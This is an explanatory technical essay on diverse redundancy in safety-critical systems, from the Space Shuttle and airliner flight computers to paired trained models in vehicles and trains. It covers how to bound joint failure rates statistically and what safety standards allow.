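The Space Shuttle flew with four computers running identical primary software. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, concerns about a software error that could affect all four, and about how complicated it was to synchronize them, led to a fifth computer with separately written software. The crew had to switch to it by hand.

In *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, Humphrey and Price explain why NASA backed up its primary flight software with a smaller, separately written program. The primary software for the first orbital flight had more than 400,000 words of code, and testing every combination of its branches would have taken the fastest computers of the time more than 10,000 years. NASA rejected a complete second version as too costly, since a backup doesn't need every function. "Semi-isolated" programmers,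 who worked for a different contractor in a different place, wrote the smaller program.

The two programs still had much in common. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) shows that IBM developed the primary software and Rockwell the backup, but both companies used the same programming language and type of computer. One contractor, Intermetrics, independently checked both programs and had earlier written part of the backup.

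Chevers reports in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that testers of the shuttle's backup software saved money by reusing data from the primary system. In one test case, the two programs' outputs agreed closely, but both were wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but the team then checked more cases and did some analysis of its own.

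The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) states that no crew had ever used the backup. The flights up to then therefore give no direct evidence of how well the backup would have worked or how often it would have failed along with the primary.

### Different computers at Airbus and Boeing

Airbus combines a fail-safe pair with hot standby. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes flight-control computers with two halves that run different software. One half commands the control surface and the other monitors it. If their results differ significantly, the computer disconnects itself. A hot standby then takes over, because the aircraft cannot stop in flight.

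On the A340-600, four such computers can control the aircraft's pitch. Two are of the "primary" type and two of the "secondary" type, and any one is enough. Three would meet the safety targets, but the fourth allows the aircraft to take off with one computer out of order.

The two types of computer have different functional specifications, and on the A380 they also have different processors and coding tools. The secondary type has fewer functions. For example, it lacks some of the protections that keep the pilot within safe flight limits. Traverse and colleagues regard it as more robust because it is simpler. Airbus also now has the two teams agree to use different components, because as the number of chip suppliers shrank, teams choosing on their own became likely to pick some of the same parts.

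Traverse and colleagues cite two cases in service where using different types of computer helped keep control available. In one, an air-conditioning failure on an A320 overheated both computers of one type, and the problem appears to have involved a component fitted to one batch of those computers. This case supports using different parts, but it provides little evidence of how often different software fails together.

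Sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when the computers that use its output are different. An Airbus A330 that had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 used a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in the measured angle between wing and airflow. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that this software had no diverse backup.

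On the 777, Boeing varied mostly the hardware. FlightGlobal describes three flight-control computers of the same design, each with three different sets of microprocessors. The evidence about the software is weaker. In a newsgroup post titled *Re*, Lockheed engineer Garlington (1996) recalls that Boeing compiled one source program with three compilers for three kinds of processor. If so, this design protects against a faulty chip or compiler, but a mistake in the source program would affect every processor.

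Boeing may have planned to use three separate programs in different languages. Ward (1996), in *Re*, another newsgroup post, recounts a magazine article that described this plan. After 18 months, Boeing reportedly stopped two of the programs and moved their programmers to testing the third. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that Boeing abandoned "a conservative development strategy" to meet its deadline, which is consistent with Ward's account but doesn't confirm it. If Boeing did move the programmers, it made the trade that Sha recommends, giving up diversity to put more work into one good version.

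### Cameras, radar and lidar

Driverless vehicles can use sensors that work on different physical principles. A camera records light from the scene, so low sun or darkness can hide a pedestrian from it. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. It works in the dark and usually in fog, but gives a coarser picture. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works at night, though fog and heavy rain scatter the light.

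Multiple sensors form redundant channels only when each group of sensors has its own model and each model produces its own list of objects. If one model receives all the data and produces a single list, an error in that model can remove a pedestrian whom every sensor detected.

Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, has described a driverless design of this kind. The company claims that one channel can drive using only cameras, and another using only radar and lidar. It has also argued that testing the two separately takes far less driving than testing a single combined system.

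That argument depends on how often the channels fail together. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the errors were independent, both channels would err in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of one channel's errors also affect the other, both err together about once in a million hours. Proving that the share is below 1% would take a lot of driving, because a 10,000-hour test would typically contain only one error per channel.

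Channels that use different sensors can still share several causes of failure. Heavy snow can impair both channels, and both may rely on the same map or power supply. The software that plans the car's path may discard an object that both channels reported correctly. The planner needs a rule for when the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not. If the rule is to brake when either sensor reports an obstacle, the car will also brake for radar echoes from harmless metal objects.

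### A simple channel beside a complex one

Redundant channels can differ in capability. In Sha's Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. A monitor lets the complex controller continue only while the simple one could still bring the system to safety. Because the monitor switches controllers based on the system's state, it does not have to detect whether the complex controller has made a mistake. Aviation engineers call this kind of arrangement run-time assurance.

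For example, a trained model might control a train's speed while a monitor can apply the brakes. At 40 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at least 0.8 metres per second every second, the train needs up to 40² / (2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the train travels 20 metres between checks. For the train to stop in time even if the model sets a bad speed, the monitor must apply the brakes before the remaining distance falls below 1,020 metres plus an allowance for brake delay and any acceleration between checks.

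The calculation works only if the monitor has the remaining distance. A signalling system can supply the end of the section that the train may enter, but the distance to a person on the track can come only from perception. A monitor for that hazard would need its own way to detect people, and no simple program does this reliably from camera images. Simplex therefore protects well against bad control decisions but much less well against missed objects.

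Designers must also choose what the monitor checks. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two of its four engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two fuel computers compared their own condition, and the "healthiest" took charge, but its remaining fault left it unable to send commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

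Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored whether fuel was properly distributed among the tanks. An alarm based on this condition could have sounded much earlier in the flight, and they expect it to cause few false alarms. Because the condition comes directly from what the aircraft needs to fly safely, a mistake in the fuel computers' detailed requirements would not carry over to it.

### Multiplying without assuming independent failures

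A simple second channel also makes it easier to calculate how reliable the pair is. Littlewood and Rushby started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim that it has no faults, and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

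Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it would never fail dangerously, however long it operated. Let a be the probability that A fails on a demand, and b the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never does, so the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
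2. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed property of the whole channel. Knowing it does not change the probability a that A fails on the next demand.

Hence

**P(pair fails) ≤ a × b**

If a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This bound holds even if the two channels' failures are not independent, because step 2 already allows B to fail whenever A does.

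The 0.01 is the chance that the project has produced a B with any dangerous fault at all, not the rate at which B fails. If B were known to fail on 1% of demands, those could include every demand on which A fails, and the pair would then fail once in a thousand demands. Out of a hundred such projects, about 99 would have a pair that never fails, and one would have a pair that fails on up to one demand in a thousand. The average is at most one failure in 100,000 demands, but an operator with only one plant does not know which kind of pair it has.

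Nobody knows a and b exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the reactor, an assessor will also trust B less. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the reactor, in which case a is 0.0001 and b is 0.001. If they did not, a is 0.0091 and b is 0.091. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is about 0.00008, eight times the 0.00001 obtained by multiplying the averages.

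Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement. They assume that the pair always fails if such a fault exists, which gives

**P(pair fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × a × b**

where a and b are now the assessor's averages if there is no common fault. With C = 0.00001, the result for the example is about 0.00002. Lowering both a and b to 0.0001 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 0.00001 because of C.

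Littlewood and Povyakalo continued this work in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of the paper's results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Let a be the probability that one channel fails on demand, and b the probability that the other channel's program is imperfect. An assessor who is 95% confident that a is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that b is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% confident that their product is below one in 100 million, even if the doubts are linked. A trustworthy value for b is hard to find, since in 2012 there was no experience in assessing the probability that a program is imperfect.

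A trained model can hardly serve as B. Evidence for perfection includes a precise statement of what the channel must do and a proof that it does so on every input. Nobody can write such a statement for recognising a person from millions of pixel values. A single dangerous failure in testing also disproves perfection, which makes b equal to 1 and the bound no better than A's own failure probability. Practical image models make errors on their test pictures, so b is already 1 for them. A very small network with a few numerical inputs might be an exception, because engineers can sometimes prove limits on its output. Other trained models belong in the role of A, with a simpler channel as B.

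### When the channels disagree

Once channels differ, the system needs a rule for handling disagreement. Stopping whenever channels disagree catches some shared errors that a majority vote would pass on, but it requires a safe state and causes unnecessary stops. Neither rule detects the error when all channels make the same mistake.

McDonnell and colleagues used a random forest and a program for finding similar cases to sort 82,332 records of network traffic into four levels of severity. The dangerous error was to rate an attack too low. The two models were both wrong on 13.4% of records, 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. When the models disagreed, the system used the more severe rating. This left 1,793 ratings too low, and the models had agreed on 90.6% of them.

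The 90.6% describes only the errors that remained after the rule was applied. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of applying the rule produced about 3,950 ratings that were too low, and the models agreed on about 41% of those (calculated from the paper's figures). Disagreement was a useful signal because it helped remove more than half of the dangerous errors, but no stricter rule for handling disagreement could have removed the 1,625 on which the models agreed.

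To find some of these, the system also sent a record to a human analyst when both models called it normal but their probabilities were uncertain. This added 5,590 records to the analysts' work. If the analysts were always right, it would have corrected about 390 more errors, or one for every 14 reviews.

McDonnell and colleagues argue that the problem grows as models improve. Their larger random forest was half a percentage point more accurate than the smaller one. With it, the models disagreed on 13.8% of records instead of 15.3%, and slightly more attacks received too low a rating. These changes are small, and the two forests also used different numbers of input features, so this is only weak evidence of a general pattern.

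### What diversity costs

The Shuttle's backup software shows how maintenance accumulates. Chevers recalls that the program was about 12,000 words when it was intended only for the landing tests, and grew to almost 100,000 words because it also had to navigate for orbital flight. Humphrey and Price say its developers started about two years behind the primary software and then had to keep up with its many changes. NASA had expected to drop the backup after the test flights, but kept it because the primary software was still changing and its errors were declining only gradually. A system with several trained models needs similar upkeep. When a camera changes, each affected model may need retraining, and earlier measurements of the models' shared errors may no longer apply.

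Making channels different also complicates the logic that connects them. Two correct programs can make different choices, for example about which of two trains should pass first. Bishop notes that the programs then need common points where they agree on a decision, which limits how differently they can work. The Shuttle's backup had to follow the primary closely enough to take over, without picking up its errors. Its designers let data flow only from the primary to the backup, which compared the values from the four primary computers and checked that they were plausible.

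This connection delayed the first launch. NASA's Jack Garman wrote that on 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, the crew and technicians could not initialise the backup. The cause was a timing error in the primary system. Chevers reports that later analysis showed the mission could have flown successfully despite the error.

A monitor that intervenes unnecessarily in flight can be dangerous. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset of the aircraft's electronics. But the aircraft was stalling, and the roll rates were real. The reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so a more reliable version would have done the same. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design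 and suggest alternatives such as checksums, which test whether data arrived intact rather than whether the values are plausible.

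## How low a failure rate can be claimed?

If a system completes n trials without failing, the testing supports a claimed failure probability of about 3/n. Adding a second channel lowers that figure only if someone can show how rarely the two channels fail together. Makers of reactors, trains and aircraft have to defend such figures in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

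### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that n separate trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). It drops to 5% when np is about 3, so the number of failure-free trials needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less often than p is

**n ≈ 3/p**

Claiming a failure rate of p takes about 3/p trials if none fail, 4.7/p if one fails, and 6.3/p if two fail. For a rate of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300 trials.

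Two channels that each fail once in a thousand trials would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. Testing each channel separately 3,000 times supports the one-in-a-thousand figures, but not the one-in-a-million figure. To show that, testers need about three million trials in which both channels receive the same input and never fail together. After only 3,000 such trials, they can claim only that both channels fail together less than once in a thousand trials, which testing a single channel had already shown.

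At one trial a minute, three million trials take nearly six years. Counting every camera frame as a trial does not shorten that time much, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. Changing the software restarts the count. FPRSA-R's 15 million flight plans would have supported a claim of a failure rate below one in five million only if a single version of the software had processed them all.

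### Butler and Finelli's argument

Failure rates in aviation have to be far lower than one in a million. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered systems whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ during a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails on one ten-hour mission in a billion averages 10 billion hours between failures. If 10,000 copies were tested simultaneously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Distinguishing this system from one that fails ten times as often would take about three failures, or 342 years.

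Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers repaired six programs each time they failed. In one program, five repairs reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would fail less than once in a billion hours after about 17 repairs, but finding the last fault would take 42 years. That estimate assumes the program receives only one input a minute in service and testing runs a thousand times faster. For the other five programs, the estimates range from 19 to 66 years.

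Redundancy allows modest failure probabilities to be multiplied into a very low one only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million executions, with a vote every second. If the programs fail independently, the probability that the vote fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, they put it anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. That upper bound is too high because it counts every failure of a single program as a failure of the vote. The true limit for three voters is one and a half times their average failure rate, or about one in 185 over an hour, which still leaves a range far too wide to support a safety claim.

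To narrow the estimate of the vote's failure rate, testers would have to measure how often each pair of programs fails together. The vote fails whenever any pair does, so for it to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair must fail together less often than that. Showing this for one pair takes as much testing as showing it for the whole system. Butler and Finelli allow that someone might find a formula that predicts joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. They see little hope of it, because the formula would need checking at failure rates too low to test.

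A long test without joint failures can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test has a 92% chance of finding no joint failure. Testers who took that result as proof of independence would claim about three failures in 10 billion hours, when the true rate is over 300 times higher. Knight and Leveson could reject independence in 1986 only because their programs failed together often enough to count. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments cannot confirm independence for programs that hardly ever fail.

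Their argument does not rule out useful measurements at higher failure rates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that engineers who only follow a standard when they could also quantify reliability may miss opportunities to reduce risk. For a protection system that is allowed to fail on one demand in a thousand, 3,000 realistic trials are often feasible.

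### When tests differ from operation

The calculation assumes that each type of input is as common in testing as it is in service. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sets the same condition for statistical evidence about trained models.

Suppose a railway runs three million trials without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. Snow makes up 1% of operation but only 0.1% of the trials. The 3,000 trials in snow support only a claim that the failure rate in snow is below one in a thousand. Failures in snow alone could amount to 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 over all operation, which is ten times the claimed rate. If the trials included no snow, the system could fail on every snowy input, which is one input in a hundred.

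This kind of mismatch distorts the evidence about redundancy even more than the evidence about a single channel. Suppose two separately trained models each fail on half of a small set of hard inputs and on 0.5% of all others, with no further dependence between them:

| | Hard inputs are 1% (operation) | Hard inputs are 0.1% (test) |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| Both models fail | 0.25% | 0.027% |
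| Share of one model's failures that the other shares | 25% | 5% |

The test shows a little over half the true failure rate for a single model, but only a ninth of the true rate of joint failures. When the first model fails, the second would therefore appear to fail with it only a fifth as often as it really does.

A remedy in TR 5469 is to test rare but harmful events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. Testers then have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service, or the overall failure rate will be wrong.

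### Measuring the shared failures

A designer can directly measure how often the second channel fails on inputs where the first has failed. This fraction is β in the hot-standby formula. If the second channel handles all n of these inputs correctly, β is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Collecting the failures from ordinary operation does not reduce the number of trials needed. A channel that fails once in a thousand trials produces about 30 failures in 30,000 trials. If the other channel shares none of them, β is below about 10%, so the pair fails less than once in 10,000 trials. Calculating the pair's limit directly from the 30,000 trials gives the same result, 3/30,000.

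The saving comes from searching where failures are common, such as in fog, in low sun or among pictures of people crouching. Suppose the search finds 300 failures of the first channel, and the second channel also fails on three of them. The measured share is 1%, with an upper limit of about 2.6%. If a separate test has shown that the first channel fails less than once in a thousand trials, the pair fails less than 2.6 times in 100,000. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the result is at least 90% rather than 95%.

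This works only if the 300 failures resemble those that occur in service. If most of them were caused by low sun but most service failures are caused by snow, the 2.6% does not apply. Three hundred failures from one underlying fault are also much weaker evidence than 300 with different causes.

Testers can guard against a misleading mixture by recording joint failures separately for each condition. Suppose two obstacle detectors on a train give these results:

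| Condition | Share of operation | Joint trials | Both fail | Upper limit per million | Contribution per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 300,000 | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Night | 9% | 100,000 | 0 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Snow | 1% | 20,000 | 2 | 315 | 3.2 |

The contributions add up to about 15 joint failures per million. Because each limit has 95% confidence, the total has at least 85%. If the railway later extends to a region where snow makes up 5% of operation and clear days 86%, the total can be recalculated without repeating the tests, and it rises to about 27. The method cannot cover a condition that nobody has thought of, because that condition has no row in the table.

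### Conservative claims

An assessor can allow for unknown conditions by assuming a minimum level of shared failure, even if the tests found none. Assuming a β of 5% raises the claimed failure rate in the hot-standby example from one per million to 51 per million. In its safety assessment principles, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation limits the result rather than β. It generally does not accept a claim of less than one common-cause failure per 100,000 demands, and it calls for a more cautious figure for complex or novel systems.

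A claimed failure rate also has to allow for doubt about the evidence. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a pair fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that the pair always fails, which would raise the average failure probability to about one in 100. But if the pair fails only when both channels fail, it cannot fail more often than either channel alone. With good evidence that one channel fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the doubt adds at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, for a total of about two in 100,000. A well-supported claim for one channel therefore limits the effect of being wrong about independence, much as the allowance for common faults does in Littlewood and Rushby's bound.

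### Industrial and automotive standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, offers a method for choosing β in a non-binding annex. The assessor scores a design on a checklist that includes channel separation, differences between the channels, staff training and environmental testing. In the 2010 edition, the best scores give a basic β of 0.5% for processing units and 1% for sensors, and the worst give 5% and 10%.

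The method covers only hardware failures, so the checklist cannot provide a β for the errors that two trained models share.

For systematic faults, IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A protection system that acts only on demand may fail on up to one demand in 100 at SIL 2, and up to one in 1,000 at SIL 3. Two components developed for one level can together meet the next level up if an analysis of common causes shows that they are sufficiently independent. Adding more components cannot raise the level any further. Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 reduces the permitted failure probability tenfold, whereas multiplying two probabilities of one in 100 would reduce it a hundredfold. IEC 61508 predates today's trained models, and TR 5469 includes an annex on applying the standard's software requirements to them.

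Carmakers use ISO 26262, under which they rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). The rating gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous development and testing must be. A designer may split a requirement between redundant parts so that each part can meet a lower level. For example, two parts that each meet ASIL B can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. This splitting is called ASIL decomposition, and *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes it as relying on redundancy and diversification.

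The parts must be sufficiently independent, and the designer has to support this with an analysis of dependent failures, which looks for causes that could make both parts fail. Copies of the same software generally do not qualify. For two separately trained models, the designer would need evidence that their shared data, labels and pretrained base do not lead to shared dangerous errors. Such evidence would be hard to provide, given the overlap in errors measured so far in image models.

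*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes splitting the requirement differently, between a trained model and a simple monitor that can trigger a safe state. In its example, the function needs ASIL D and the monitor meets ASIL B. This avoids having to prove that two models are independent, but the model would still have to meet ASIL B. If the model cannot meet any level, the monitor has to meet ASIL D alone.

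### Aircraft software and reactor controls

DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities use for aircraft software, covers programs written separately to perform the same function, which it calls multiple-version dissimilar software. It notes that engineers usually cannot measure how different the versions are, or how much protection the difference gives. Dissimilar versions therefore normally count as extra protection on top of the usual verification of each version. A developer may do less verification only if the system's safety assessment shows that the consequences are acceptable. The guidance does not assign failure rates to levels of development rigour, so it gives no probabilities that could be multiplied across versions.

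In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to assess the safety of the whole system containing a trained model. Aviation safety assessments already include a search for common causes of failure, so a developer who relied on two models would have to look for errors that both had learned.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its policy on common-cause failures in digital controls in May 2023. Writing for the NRC staff in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) had asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, including designs without a diverse automatic backup. The commissioners agreed, with some edits. The new text, which Veil (2023) sent to staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, requires an applicant to show for each postulated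 common-cause failure that the design can reasonably prevent it, that the plant can mitigate it, or that it adds little risk.

A backup of a different kind is acceptable if the applicant documents why the same failure is unlikely to affect it. It may perform a different function, and it may depend on a person if there is enough time to act. The plant must have such a backup if a failure would add significant risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate. The plant also needs separate displays and manual controls in the main control room, unless the applicant proposes an alternative that suits the plant's level of safety.

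The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) describes for its reviewers when diversity is enough to drop a common-cause failure from further analysis. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could disable the function, or engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. The guidance also mentions a method for scoring a system's diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the only justification.

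The guidance states that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. Reviewers therefore check whether diversity or testing has removed the concern, whether the consequences for the plant are acceptable, or whether a risk analysis justifies the design. They do not multiply the failure probabilities of two programs.

The rule on shared tools would be hard to meet with two trained models. Most developers train their models with one of a few software frameworks, and a defect in a shared labelling tool could put the same error into both models. Testing could not remove the concern for a camera model, because the tests have to include every possible combination and sequence of inputs. There are about 10^24,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

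### Standards for trained models

TR 5469 covers N-version programming for neural networks, on the premise that independently trained models are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. To reduce shared faults, it suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware and types of AI. It says there are many measures of diversity but sets no minimum for any of them.

The relevant clause gives no numerical credit for independence. A developer who relies on redundancy may argue that the networks have no common-cause failures, but must base the argument on verification and validation and demonstrate through simulation that such failures are absent. Read literally, the clause requires more than simulation can show. A million simulated inputs without a joint failure support a joint failure probability below about three in a million, and only for the conditions that the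 simulator reproduces. If the simulator renders snow unrealistically, its results for snow are of little use, however many inputs it generates.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the multi-part successor to TR 5469, was still in preparation in spring 2026. Voting on a draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April. The first part will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only offers guidance. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, the requirements will cover methods and architectures for using AI in safety functions, and developers are to apply them together with existing safety standards. Rules such as those in IEC 61508 on combining components would therefore still apply.

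For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts TR 5469's patterns for redundant designs. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project instead has to build its own argument for safety. Under that approach, a developer who relies on separate training has to supply evidence that the models fail differently.

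Such an argument needs a target for how often the models may fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. Engineers have not done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. For two redundant models, the conversion also depends on how many errors they share. If the pair is allowed to miss one hazard in 100,000, each model can be allowed to miss about one in 316 if their errors are independent, but only about one in 5,000 if they share 5% of their errors.

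ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of proposed standards, shows plans for separate parts on concepts and general requirements.
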